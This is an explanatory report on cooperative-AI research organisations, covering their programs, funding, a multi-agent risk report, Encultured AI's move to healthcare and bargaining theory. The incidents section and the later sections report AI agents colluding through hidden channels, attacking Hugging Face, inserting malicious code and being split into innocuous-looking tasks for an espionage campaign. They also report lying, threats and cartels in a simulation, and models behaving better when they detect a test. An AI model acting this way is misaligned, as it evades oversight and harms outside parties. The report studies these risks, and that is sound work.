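Participants spent half of the 2026 school on team projects. The winning team proposed to study two agents that bargain once, each without full information. It asked whether changing what the agents know could produce a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves every party at least as well off as before, however the bargaining goes.

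The foundation holds a yearly retreat of about three days for senior researchers. Around 30 people attended in 2023 and 38 in 2024. A majority of the 2024 attendees said the retreat had led to new projects or collaborations.

The PhD fellowship began in 2025 with 16 fellows. The foundation reported 150 applications in its accounts and 177 in its announcement. The larger figure is probably final, since the foundation later described 240 applications as a 35 percent increase. Reviewers judged about 30 percent of the first year's applications relevant and of high quality. Eight fellows received full funding, and the other eight received smaller benefits. One fellow, Chandler Smith, already worked for the foundation as a research engineer.

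For 2026 the foundation chose 14 of the 240 applicants. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026) offers the best fellows up to $40,000 a year for up to three years toward living costs, and describes these scholars as the top 1 percent of applicants. That would be two or three people, far fewer than the eight who had full funding a year earlier. The research plans had moved closer to current AI systems. One fellow will look inside language models for the mechanisms that let agents coordinate covertly. Another will build a testbed (a simulated environment for measuring agents' behavior) that includes decoy agents designed to tempt others into colluding.

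The African fellowship ran in Cape Town from January to April 2026. A local charity, AI Safety South Africa, organized it, and the foundation supplied money and research oversight. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* (2025), an appeal on a crowdfunding site, reported a cost of about $20,500 per fellow and more than 1,000 applicants. The organizers then had money for six fellows and wanted 12 to 15, because a small group gives its members fewer contacts. They ended up with ten fellows, who would cost about twice the $100,000 the foundation had pledged, at $20,500 each.

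According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, the fellows came from eight countries, including South Africa and Sudan. Oscar Duys and Joseph Low built Habermolt, a tool for testing whether AI agents can faithfully represent people's views when debating each other. Omer Abead designed a test of whether agents can identify when it is appropriate to share private information with other agents.

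### Where the participants went

Several people took part in more than one program. Claude Formanek, a doctoral student in Cape Town and one of the first PhD fellows, became research manager of the African fellowship. He then won the poster prize at the 2026 summer school, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026). Duys and Low took their work from Cape Town to the same summer school and received an honorable mention. The foundation paid for Zora Che to attend MATS, a program that pairs junior AI safety researchers with mentors, according to its *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*. She became a PhD fellow in 2025.

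These people stayed in the field, but their names come from the foundation's own announcements, which would not include anyone who left. It is also unclear how many of them needed the foundation to get started. At least nine of the 30 PhD fellows had a supervisor who had already received one of its grants, and three of the four members of the winning team at the 2026 summer school were already its PhD fellows. This overlap is partly a success, because a young field needs people who keep meeting and working together. But supporting the students of existing grantees adds fewer new researchers than the total number of people supported.

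### Activity counts and slow results

Attendance figures and pleased participants arguably show only that the Cooperative AI Foundation was busy and that people liked its events. The foundation also measured its own success in 2023 mainly by whether it had completed its planned activities. Its table for 2024 marks nine of 11 activities as complete, including the launch of the new grant process. The process did launch, but it distributed less than half of its budget.

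The foundation's reply that results take years was reasonable in March 2025. Tilli conceded then that the first impact report mostly covered activities, because many projects were still running. A doctorate takes several years, and other researchers need time to build on a paper.

The reply has since become weaker. By December 2026, 12 of the 17 grants in the table had passed their planned end dates, and more than three years had gone by since the first summer school. The foundation could now report what each project found and who has built on it. It could also ask the roughly 50 people who attended in 2023 what they work on today. Their answers would be a much better test of the summer school than those of the 2024 attendees, 74 percent of whom said just after an enjoyable week in Santa Cruz that they felt more motivated.

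### The risk report and the EU Code of Practice

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which Lewis Hammond and colleagues wrote for the foundation, came out in February 2025. It argues that the use of autonomous agents will spread because they give companies and people a competitive advantage, and that agents belonging to different owners will increasingly deal with each other. Groups of agents can then fail in ways that no test of a single agent would reveal. Agents may collude against the people they serve, come into conflict, or react to one another in ways that make a whole system unstable, as in the 2010 flash crash. A group may develop abilities or goals that none of its members has, which the report calls emergent agency. Attackers can also exploit the connections between agents.

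The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* (2025) presents the report as a basis for research and policy. The most prominent use so far is in a $10 million joint funding call in 2026, which names the report as one of three papers that inspired it. The other two come from Google DeepMind and ARIA, the British research agency, which both issued the call with the foundation and Schmidt Sciences. Because all three papers come from the call's issuers, the list may be partly a courtesy, but other funders still put their names and money behind research on the report's subject. Use by people unconnected to the foundation is harder to show. *Safety's Second Way*, an online essay, lists the report among its references, but that is weak evidence of influence.

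The foundation also presented a short version of the draft report to the European Union, which during 2024 was preparing a Code of Practice to help developers of general-purpose AI models comply with its AI Act. The foundation joined two working groups, one on classifying risks and one on reducing them. It reported that later drafts of the code included most of its proposed additions on multi-agent risks to the list of risks.

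If that is right, it is the foundation's most concrete effect on policy. But the claim comes from the foundation itself, and its accounts cover only the drafts up to the end of 2024. Many organizations took part, so others may have asked for the same changes. Listing these risks also matters less than requiring tests for them.

The foundation turned more directly to governance in February 2026, when it and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, held a workshop in Paris for 40 experts in policy, law, ethics and technical research. The resulting memo, summarized in the foundation's *New Memo* (2026), recommends standard identities for agents, so that investigators can trace who is responsible for what an agent does. It also recommends testing agents in groups, monitoring them constantly with automatic containment, and setting up a system for reporting incidents early. To give companies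 reasons to take part, it proposes liability rules, insurance and purchasing standards. The proposals are sensible but general, and the memo has been public for only three months.

### Incidents that fit the warnings

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) examines three cases on the foundation's behalf. In the first, agents undergoing an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated through a hidden message board made of file names in a compromised software system. The agents called themselves a "swarm", and one justified continuing by noting that its peers were doing it.

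In the second case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it. Copies of the model in separate test runs coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other copies had created.

The third case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group had one copy of Claude divide the campaign into harmless-looking tasks, then gave those tasks to other copies. A burglar could similarly ask one helper when a family goes on holiday, another which windows have no locks, and a third where to rent a van, so that no helper sees a reason to refuse.

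Anderson's first lesson is that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe. He cites a theoretical result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that a group of corrigible agents, meaning agents that let people correct them or shut them down, can still resist correction. Akash Agrawal is one of the 2026 PhD fellows and Hammond is the foundation's research director, so this result is also a product of the foundation's own programs.

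The second lesson is that copies of a model tend to go wrong together when they face the same situation. Many safety arguments rest on evidence that current models have no consistent hidden goal. Anderson points out that a large group could become dangerous without one if something in a shared environment triggered the same bad behavior in every copy. He therefore wants models from a different family to monitor the agents.

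Anderson's claim that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than their members is more speculative. An agent with a large goal has more reason to recruit others, so groups should form around large goals. Groups that survive attempts to stop them should also be the most persistent. But the OpenAI swarm pursued only the answers to its test, and Anderson acknowledges that the evidence is mixed.

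Anderson's last lesson is about training. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them too ready to defer to other agents. Training for competition can cause the opposite problem. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in a business simulation called Vending Bench Arena. The behavior disappeared when Anthropic left out that training and related business training. Developers want agents that cooperate without colluding and resist hostile agents without provoking conflict, but nobody yet knows how to train for both.

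Some of the evidence is less alarming. The agents that found the message board had probably already been looking for ways to cheat, so the swarm may have encouraged bad behavior more than caused it. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for the test and used models with weakened refusals. Anthropic found that a coordinated swarm discovers about as many software vulnerabilities as agents working separately with the same amount of computation.

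Anderson writes, with some justification, that "none of this was unanticipated". The 2025 report warned of groups with "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual", which describes the espionage campaign well. But the warning is broad enough to fit many possible events, and Anderson is not an ideal judge of the foundation's predictions because he works there.

The cases also differ from the problem that the foundation set out to solve in 2021, which was harm caused by agents failing to cooperate across competing interests, as the two farms' agents did. In each case, the agents ran on one company's models, worked for a single tester or hacking group, and cooperated too well, against the wishes of people outside the group. This supports the foundation's later work on collusion much more than its original hope that better cooperative skills would do more good than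 harm.

The leading companies have been slow to test for any of this, at least in public. In August 2026, a year and a half after the risk report, the only multi-agent evaluations Anderson could find in the system cards that developers publish with new models were Vending Bench Arena and some basic tests for Anthropic's Opus 5.

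## What did Encultured AI plan to build, and why did it move to healthcare?

Encultured AI set out to make multi-agent tests possible four years before Anderson looked for them. Its founders, Andrew Critch and Nick Hay, planned an online video game in which experimental AI systems would interact with ordinary players while researchers observed whether the players still enjoyed themselves. By late 2024 the company had moved from games to helping patients with their medical records. It does not appear to have released a game, and the founders have said little about why they stopped working on one.

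### The gap the founders saw

Critch and Hay explained their plan in three posts, ending with the launch announcement in August 2022. In the first, they listed the areas of AI safety that already had the attention of researchers worried about human extinction: making AI systems truthful, teaching them what people want, working out what goes on inside them, and keeping them reliable in unfamiliar situations. Those researchers were also starting to pay attention to cooperative AI and to ways for people with conflicting values to share control of one system. The founders wanted AI systems to cooperate better with people but not collude with each other.

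The founders thought two subjects were missing altogether. One was how to look after living things, which differ in many ways from the abstract agents of most AI theory. People have soft bodies and imperfect organs, and their health can fail at every scale, from cells to friendships to relations between countries. They also depend on boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, homes and borders. Safety researchers often want an AI system to minimize side effects, and the founders thought respecting boundaries would often be a more specific goal.

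Critch and Hay took some of their evidence from the biologist Michael Levin, who studies the channels through which neighboring cells exchange signals. According to the founders, his work shows that opening and closing these channels can make genetically cancerous cells behave normally and healthy cells form tumors, without changing their genes. They concluded that a cell's good or bad behavior depends heavily on how it manages its boundary with the cells around it, and believed that similar principles might hold for people, communities and AI systems. That is a big leap from a finding about cells, but researchers could have tested the idea in a simulated world.

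The other missing subject was culture. People spend years learning the language and customs of those around them, whereas cats everywhere use roughly the same body language. The founders wanted researchers to test AI systems in simulations of simple human-like cultures as well as among isolated agents. They also worried that an AI system could change a culture by taking part in it, causing people's values to drift without anyone choosing the change.

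Existing tests covered little of this, so the company began by writing a physics engine, software that simulates how objects in a virtual world move and collide. It was meant to let people and AI agents interact in much finer detail than typed messages allow. The founders expected a growing number of researchers, inside and outside the company, to build their own experiments on the platform over the next decade.

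### Why a game won over healthcare

The platform needed many human users, because testing whether an AI system can adopt another's values is most interesting when those values belong to a person. The founders first thought of paying people to take part, and wanted the work to be pleasant, partly to keep the payments down. They then decided to offer a service that people would want for its own sake. Encultured AI compared six kinds of service in the second post.

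| Service | Could the company grow safely? | Good source of data? | Calming for relations between states? | Allows tests of physical help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Yes | Yes | Potentially | Yes, in simulation |
| Healthcare | Yes | Hard to obtain | Yes | Yes |
| Agriculture | Maybe | Weak | Yes | Yes |
| Therapy | Maybe | Hard to obtain | Unclear | No |
| Social media | Maybe | Yes | Not very | No |
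| Education | With more difficulty | Yes | Not very | No |

"Safely" meant that the company could follow market incentives and still serve its goals. Education did poorly here because parents and governments pay for it, while children and students use it. The fourth column reflected concern about arms races. Governments do not much mind when a rival gets better at farming or medicine, but they might see advanced teaching software as a propaganda tool.

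Healthcare was a close second to video games. It matched or beat them on every criterion except data, where privacy laws would have made it hard for the company to learn from its users. Prosthetic limbs and other wearable devices would have let it study physical help to real people, which a game could only simulate. The founders chose games because players could generate plenty of data without sharing their medical histories.

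Encultured's founders decided against social media because it had no good way to represent physical bodies, though they noted that language models were "exploding in popularity" and that social media was ripe for experiments with them. Their reason looks more doubtful now. ChatGPT came out three months after the launch, and most of the agents that now worry safety researchers work through text and code. A platform built around bodies would have missed much of what those agents do.

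### Fun as a safety test

Under the plan in the launch post, a laboratory would test an experimental AI system by putting it into a game world where many people were already enjoying themselves in different ways. Encultured AI argued that the system probably should not act on its own in the real world if it ruined the players' fun, either openly by wrecking what they had built or gradually by changing the game's culture in ways they disliked. If the game became popular enough, the company would challenge the leading laboratories to have their AI play "in a way that humans end up endorsing."

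This testbed would have been unusual because the AI agent being tested would have interacted with paying customers who had not come to do research. DeepMind's multi-agent testbeds mostly surrounded the agent with other AI agents. Human players would notice harms that no programmer had thought to measure. A busy game would also be a small example of what ARCHES calls a multi/multi setting, one with many people and many AI systems.

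The founders believed that commercial success and safety research would support each other, since players pay for what they enjoy. But enjoyment is an imperfect guide to what is good for people. An AI system that flattered players or kept them playing late into the night might make the game more popular and pass the simple version of the test. Asking what players "end up endorsing" is better, because people can regret something they enjoyed at the time, but endorsement is much harder to measure.

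The company promised that its game would encourage cooperation more than other games do and, if players demanded violence, would also reward those who found ways to avoid it. It also promised that its developers would watch for any sign that characters in the game could suffer, and would guard against AI systems that improved themselves and escaped onto the internet. The founders considered both dangers very unlikely with the AI of 2022. They also said the company would not save the world by itself and did not want the power needed to do so.

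### Doubts about the game

Many commenters on the launch post liked the goal but doubted the plan. The bluntest had been on several small teams of first-time game makers, all of which had failed within a month or two. This commenter found plenty about AI on the company's website but nothing about what players would do, and found no job listing for a game designer. The commenter estimated about an 80 percent chance that the founders would be shocked by the difficulty and give up within a year, and advised them to build AI for existing studios instead, in exchange for permission to run experiments in their games.

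Another reader pointed out that the website already listed a game developer on the team. The first reader admitted missing this but still could not tell what the game was about. A defender agreed that pessimism was a sensible starting point for projects like this one, but thought the forecast went too far because Critch had built several successful organizations outside gaming. That record is relevant, but it is weak evidence of whether he could make a game that strangers would pay to play.

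A designer of games that mix cooperation with competition made a more specific criticism. Developers in an established genre can copy solutions that already work, but those creating a new genre have to discover what the challenge is and why anyone would enjoy it, then explain both to players. Encultured AI was trying to do this while also building a research platform, so its game could fail before the company ran any useful experiments.

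The reader correctly predicted that the founders would give up the game, which they did within about two years. The company has not published the date it stopped work on the game, so nobody can tell whether that happened within one year or score the 80 percent forecast properly. It is also unknown whether the founders stopped because making games was difficult.

### An AI that knows it is playing

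One reader objected separately that once an AI system realizes it is being tested in a game, its behavior there is almost no evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Thousands of players who made no effort to hide the test would soon reveal it, the reader argued, and a capable system could easily trick them. A small group of experts could keep the test secure but would produce too little data. A second reader agreed that the risk was serious and suggested limiting the public game to AI systems that had already passed other checks and testing new ones only under high security.

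Later research has supported the central worry. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A video game is probably easier to distinguish from real use than those tests, which were at least meant to look realistic.

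A model can look safer in a test than it is, because recognizing the test changes its behavior. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues studied models that secretly break rules or hide information. The models did this less when their reasoning showed awareness of a test, and more when the researchers removed that awareness.

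This weakens the game as a way to show that a system is safe, but it could still have shown that a system is dangerous. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during what they knew to be a cybersecurity test, so knowing about a test does not always prevent bad behavior. An AI system that spoiled the game for everyone would have failed whether or not it knew it was in a game. The simple version of the founders' test only needed to catch such failures. Their challenge to the leading laboratories needed more, because a laboratory whose system played nicely would want to treat the result as evidence that the system would behave well in the real world.

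The players also complicate the objection, because they would have been real people, and an AI system that bullied or deceived them would have done real harm. The game would have been close to the actual job of a system meant to entertain people or keep them company, but researchers would have learned much less from it about a system meant to run a power station.

### The company's money and staff

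Encultured AI is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits to a public purpose. Protocol Labs' job-board listing, *Encultured AI*, gives the company's founding year as 2021 and its location as Oakland, California. Being listed there does not mean that Protocol Labs invested in the company. Critch began working full-time as chief executive in spring 2022 and kept about one day a week for research at Berkeley, according to a copy of his personal page in Longterm Wiki's *Andrew Critch*.

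The only available figure for the company's funding comes from a commercial database entry, VCBacked's *Encultured AI* (2023), which reports that the company raised $4.1 million in total, most recently in an early investment round in March 2023. The entry does not name the investors, and no public filing or company statement seems to confirm the figure. If the figure is right, the company had a little over a quarter of what the Cooperative AI Foundation's donor pledged in 2021, and it was trying to pay for a physics engine, an online game and a research program. Commercial studios often spend much more on a game alone.

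The number of employees is not public either. The founders were hiring in August 2022, and Tech Policy Press' undated contributor page, *Andrew Critch*, calls the company "small". In 2024, Critch called Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a major donor to AI safety research, "my cofounder", but did not name the venture.

The team also has little to show for its work on the game. It had started on the physics engine by the time of the first post, and Critch later wrote that he had worked on the dangers of multiple AI systems within video game environments designed to include relationships of care. The team therefore probably built something, but it does not seem to have released a playable version, a benchmark or a paper describing the platform.

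### From games to patients

The change was visible by about August 2024, when a reader returning to the two-year-old launch post noticed that the company's blog now described work in healthcare. The company explained briefly that its research on how people and AI interact had always been meant to help far beyond entertainment, and that it had come to see healthcare as a likely next step after gaming. This fits the 2022 comparison, in which healthcare had nearly been chosen.

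Critch gave a much fuller account in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (October 2024). He estimated a 20 percent chance that somebody would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the following year, and an 80 percent chance that it would arrive before the end of 2029. He thought humanity had only about a 15 percent chance of surviving the change.

Critch gave a 35 percent chance that people would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result. He gave a further 50 percent chance that humanity would keep control at first and then slowly give it up, with the last people dying between about 2040 and 2050. Humanity gets past the first systems in 65 percent of cases, so he expected about three-quarters of those to end in extinction too.

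He called the slower process "extinction by industrial dehumanization". In this scenario, companies automate one industry after another until machines can mine, manufacture, transport and trade without people as workers or customers. The machine economy then grows at people's expense, and they die out from pollution, exhausted resources or war. Critch expected between 1 and 10 percent of people to tolerate or support this. He called their attitude "successionism", meaning acceptance that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes. He believed, based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, that more than 1 percent of AI developers already held this attitude.

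Obedient AI would not prevent such an outcome, because it would also serve owners who did not care whether humanity survived, which is the same problem as with the two farms, on a much larger scale.

Critch's remedy was to strengthen industries that depend on serving people. A healthcare company needs living patients, so it has a commercial reason to support policies that keep people alive. If such industries also gained enough from AI over the next five years or so, they might have the wealth and political influence to compete with industries that served only machines. Critch described the aim as "regulatory capture on the part of humanity", meaning that humans would bend the rules in their own favor, as an industry does in ordinary regulatory capture.

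He also had personal reasons. He thought loss of control had become much less neglected since he started working on it in 2012, and that he was better at preparing for problems five or more years away. He also thought helping patients was worthwhile even if humanity did not survive. He still spent at least one day a week working on loss of control.

The argument explains why someone with these beliefs might start a healthcare company better than it explains why Encultured gave up its game. Critch listed entertainment, along with farming and education, among the industries that serve people and not machines, and a successful game studio would have needed living customers just as a healthcare company does.

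The purpose of the business had changed too. In 2022 the founders wanted a service mainly to supply human data for safety tests, and privacy law made healthcare a poor choice. By 2024 Critch valued healthcare as an industry that should exist and grow, and the company promised not to train AI on sensitive patient data. Privacy law still limited the use of patient data, but this no longer mattered much because the company had stopped looking for that kind of data.

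### What readers made of the argument

Readers raised several objections in the comments on *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. One did not see why the slow process would matter, since any AI powerful enough to run the economy without people could probably kill them quickly. Critch answered that he had counted the two routes to extinction separately. He agreed that loss of control was the more likely cause of an extinction completed within ten years, but said the slow process could continue until 2050.

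The same reader asked how humanity could keep the rules in its favor once it had no economic, political or military power. Critch replied that it could not, so people must keep some of that power. He wanted to preserve the influence that people still have over healthcare as its final customers. His answer is consistent, but it makes the plan depend on power that he expected humanity to lose. It also leaves open how much influence patients would have over the companies that make chips or weapons.

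Another objection was that machines can multiply much faster than people, so an economy that serves machines could soon dwarf every human industry, however healthy. On this view, people survive only if the machines, or whoever controls them, choose to share, and more AI-assisted medicine would do little to bring that about.

One commenter also questioned the diagnosis. People who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most wealth and political power, so the problem may be less a lack of support for survival than a lack of agreement that the danger is real and on what to do about it. If so, AI tools that help people reason and settle factual disputes might do more good than healthcare companies. Critch estimated that up to a tenth of people would go along with extinction, but this answers the objection only if those people hold far more than their share of power. He expected them to gain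 power as automation progressed but didn't explain in detail how.

Some readers were more sympathetic, including one who agreed that the slow route might be at least as dangerous as an early loss of control but gave both lower probabilities. The weakest part of the case is probably the link between the danger and the company. Even if human-centered industries could protect humanity, healthcare is already one of the largest industries in the world, and one more small firm would barely change its political influence. Critch claimed only that he and his colleagues might make a real contribution and encourage others to start similar businesses.

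### HealthcareAgents and theMultiplicity.ai

The company began doing business as HealthcareAgents. When a reader complained that its website was vague, Critch explained the service. Patients could hire the company to gather their medical records in one place, research a question about their health, and prepare questions for a doctor's appointment. The staff used AI tools that they built as they went along. Patients could have their data deleted afterwards or come back for more research. Critch compared the business to PicnicHealth, which also collects records but uses them to match patients with clinical trials.

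This service is useful for someone with a complicated illness and several doctors, but it is far from multi-agent safety. HealthcareAgents did not test how AI systems from different owners behaved together, or give other researchers a platform for doing so. It is connected to the problem of 2020 through Critch's theory about the economy.

The business still looked experimental in March 2026. Encultured AI's *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare* offered support for clinicians and help for patients, mostly in the United States. According to the form, visitors might have come from advertisements for HealthcareAgents, BayesMed, CureWith, HealthyWith, HealWith or MedThrough, all names the company was trying out. Testing six names at once suggests that the company did not yet have a large, settled customer base. It has not published its revenue or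 number of clients.

By April 2026 Critch had added theMultiplicity.ai to his personal page, listing it with Encultured AI and HealthcareAgents under a single job as chief executive and co-founder. It therefore seems to be another product or brand of the same business, though he does not explain there what it does. The page still listed Encultured AI as doing business as HealthcareAgents. The company has left almost no public trace since then, so its condition in late 2026 is uncertain, and it may be growing quietly or close to dormant.

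### The missing post-mortem

The reader who noticed the move to healthcare in 2024 also asked Critch to explain what the company had tried and why it had stopped. By July 2026, nobody had replied under the launch post. Critch wrote regularly on the same site between December 2022 and March 2026, but none of his titles suggests a post-mortem of the game. He may have discussed it in a comment, but a full account does not appear to exist.

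Other explanations for the end of the game are guesswork, and the founders have not confirmed any of them. The critics of 2022 would say that the founders underestimated game design. The money may have run short, since $4.1 million would not have lasted long. Language models may also have made a physics-based world look like the wrong place to test AI, or made a healthcare service much easier to build. These explanations are all plausible, and more than one could be true.

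This silence makes it harder for other researchers to decide whether to take up the idea, perhaps starting from the company's designs and prototypes. A team that tried today would have to find out for itself whether the difficulty lay in the game, the physics engine, the funding or the test.

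## How did the Center on Long-Term Risk's work on AI conflict change?

The Center on Long-Term Risk also changed direction, but unlike Encultured AI it published its reasons. In 2020 it mainly studied how to keep powerful AI systems from fighting each other. By 2026 most of its researchers studied how a single language model comes to behave maliciously, while a smaller group continued to work on bargaining. Between those years, the center survived a funding shortage and lost two leaders in eight months. Its best-known results came after the change and have little to do with how AI systems interact.

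### Why a charity concerned with suffering studies bargaining

The Center on Long-Term Risk works on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomically large scale. Its *About us* page explains that this focus comes from the ethical view that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering. On this view, AI could cause something worse than human extinction.

An AI system with a strange goal might kill people who are in its way, but it has no particular reason to make them suffer, though making threats can give it one. An agent that wants a concession will threaten whatever the other side cares about most, and if the other side cares about people, the most effective threat is to hurt them. The threat works only if the other side believes it, so the agent may bind itself to carry it out. If the other side still refuses, people suffer even though neither side wanted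 that. Alignment does not remove this danger, because an AI system that cares about people gives its rivals something to threaten.

In a 2022 series of posts, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page summarizes, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni responded to the objection that intelligent agents would make a deal because fighting wastes resources they could share. They argued that very capable AI systems might still fight when fighting harms them, and that a war that is terrible for people might do the systems little harm. Capable agents can also misjudge each other. In an example from an earlier post by the center, one side launches its nuclear weapons after the other wrongly assumes it is bluffing.

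### The 2020 agenda and its results

Jesse Clifton's 2020 agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, set out technical and governance research for avoiding such conflicts. It drew on international relations, game theory, behavioral economics and computer science. A post from the same year described what a solution would look like. It treated the people who deploy AI systems as players in a game, with each player's choice of AI system as a move. A good set of systems would lead to an outcome that scores well on some measure of everyone's welfare. It would also leave no player able to gain by switching to a different design, because an agreement that rewards cheating will not last.

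Clifton and Riché built "learning tit-for-tat" agents along these lines in 2020. The agents aimed for the best joint outcome and punished a partner that departed from the plan. They could not fully observe how a partner made its decisions, so they inferred from its behavior whether it was following a cooperative method. In two social dilemmas, the agents cooperated with copies of themselves and mostly avoided exploitation by selfish learners.

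Strangers, unlike copies, don't share a measure of welfare. Stastny and colleagues, including Clifton and Allan Dafoe, addressed this problem in a 2021 workshop paper on normative disagreement, where agents want to cooperate but disagree about what a good outcome is.

The center began working with language models in 2022, well before it adopted its present agenda. This work included Welfare Diplomacy, a 2023 test of how well language models cooperate in a version of the board game Diplomacy. Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation was a co-author. The foundation also funded a project by Eugene Vinitsky at New York University that planned to use the game to test whether agents can form stable coalitions with unfamiliar partners. This is modest evidence that the center's work was useful to others, though the foundation was involved in both projects.

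Much of the Center on Long-Term Risk's other research reached few people. In an appeal for donations for 2023, the center admitted that it had not shared a significant majority of that year's work on conflict with its intended readers, and that its series of posts on when such work makes a difference "didn't get much engagement". The appeal included a testimonial from Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who was glad that somebody was doing the work but thought the center spent effort on "what seem to me like obvious dead-ends".

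### A safe Pareto improvement in numbers

The center still develops one idea from this period, the safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to bargaining that leaves no party worse off. The winning team at the 2026 summer school proposed to study this kind of change. Caspar Oesterheld proposed an early version of the idea in 2016 while working at the center, and he and Vincent Conitzer formalized the general idea in 2021.

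Suppose two AI agents, A and B, are dividing a resource, and each can demand most of it or concede. The first number in each pair is A's payoff.

| | B concedes | B demands |
|---|---|---|
| **A concedes** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A demands** | 5, 1 | −10, −10 |

If both agents demand, they fight and each loses 10. Before bargaining, they agree that each will lose only 2 in a clash. For example, they might simulate a war and honor the result instead of fighting. The other three outcomes stay the same, and each agent bargains exactly as it would have without the agreement.

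Let *p* be the probability that A demands and *q* the probability that B does. If they choose independently, they clash with probability *pq*. The agreement raises each agent's payoff by 8 when they clash, so each agent's expected gain is 8*pq*, which is never negative. If both demand half the time, each agent's expected payoff rises from −0.25 to 1.75. If one of them never demands, they never clash, and the agreement doesn't change either agent's payoff.

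The main attraction is that the agents do not have to agree on what division would be fair. Ordinary proposals for peaceful bargaining require the parties to accept some standard of fairness, and they may fight over the standard. Here they need only agree that they want any conflict to do less damage. Neither side gives up bargaining power, since each makes the same demands as before.

### When the guarantee fails

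The calculation keeps *p* and *q* fixed, but agents have more reason to demand when a fight does less damage. Suppose each agent adjusts its behavior until demanding and conceding have the same expected payoff. In the original game, A expects 5 − 15*q* from demanding and 3 − 2*q* from conceding. These are equal when *q* is 2/13, so each agent demands about 15 percent of the time and has an expected payoff of about 2.69.

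When each agent loses only 2 in a clash, A expects 5 − 7*q* from demanding. A now expects the same from either choice when *q* is 2/5, so each agent demands 40 percent of the time and expects only 2.2. Clashes become almost seven times as common, rising from about 2 percent of encounters to 16 percent. Both agents end up worse off even though each clash is much milder. The center's researchers doubt that real agents would settle into this kind of balance, but agents would be tempted to demand more either way.

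The agents must therefore bargain as if a clash still meant a loss of 10, and each must have good reason to believe the other is doing the same. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni distinguishes two versions of this requirement. The weaker version requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not the other side joins the scheme. The stronger version also requires that demand to be the one it would have made had it known from the start that the other side would refuse. An agent that demands 60 percent from everyone meets the weaker version, but it fails the stronger one if it would have demanded only 50 percent had it known the other side would refuse. It is asking everyone for more because it expects the scheme to soften any fight. Researchers disagree about whether the stronger version is necessary.

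Agents may also prefer different substitutes for war. A might propose one in which A loses 1 and B loses 3, while B proposes the reverse. Either is better for both than a war in which each loses 10, but they would still have to bargain over which to use, and they could fight over that.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé proved that agents would choose to take part under certain conditions. In their model, each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program, and the programs can renegotiate after a bad outcome. Given certain beliefs about the other side, each player prefers to renegotiate and is guaranteed at least its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse. In the table, that payoff is 1, so successful renegotiation would be even better than the scheme in which each agent lost 2. They also proved that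 renegotiation cannot guarantee a player more than this lowest payoff.

These conditions are demanding. The players must commit at the same time, be able to check how the other's program would have responded to programs it did not face, and not expect anyone who refuses the scheme to bargain harder against those who accept it. DiGiovanni's agenda lists all three as assumptions the center wants to relax or understand better, and unpublished work suggests that simultaneous commitment may not be essential.

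### Why agents might not use one by default

DiGiovanni accepts that capable AI systems will probably discover the scheme for themselves. The center still argues for working on it now because an early decision by people or weaker AI systems could make it unavailable later.

One way is for two AI systems to commit too early. Each might bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource before learning that the other has done the same. The demands would then total 120 percent, and neither successor could back down.

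A sensible safety rule could have the same effect. One kind of safe Pareto improvement gives an AI system a "surrogate goal", a new goal that it prioritizes slightly above its original one. The new goal might be to keep some worthless metal discs intact, so that rivals threaten the discs instead of people. If bargaining then fails, only the discs are destroyed. But if developers forbade the system to change its values without human approval, and a war killed everybody who could approve the change, it could never adopt the surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests a narrow exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot reach any humans.

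This example is far-fetched, and a developer might reasonably worry more about a clause that lets an AI system rewrite its values when nobody is watching. DiGiovanni thinks the exception would add little risk of misalignment, but a system trying to escape control would have a reason to claim that its new goal was a surrogate and that nobody was available. The center's more modest proposals seem easier to defend, such as testing whether current models recommend rash commitments and adding good explanations of the idea to training data. DiGiovanni concedes that results from today's models may not apply to future ones.

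### Money, staff and leadership

The center's finances have been less steady than the Cooperative AI Foundation's, though the center has more sources of money. Its donors include Macroscopic Ventures, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The income and spending figures below come from the Charity Commission's *Financial history* and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Budget*, and the staff numbers come from OpenCharities' *Center on Long-Term Risk*.

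| Period | Income | Spending | Reserves at end | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021–Dec 2022 | £3.38m | £1.72m | £1.65m | 15 |
| 2023 | £3.04m | £2.01m | £2.69m | 13 |
| 2024 | £2.31m | £2.36m | £2.64m | 17 |
| 2025 (budget) | £1.97m | £1.50m | not given | not given |

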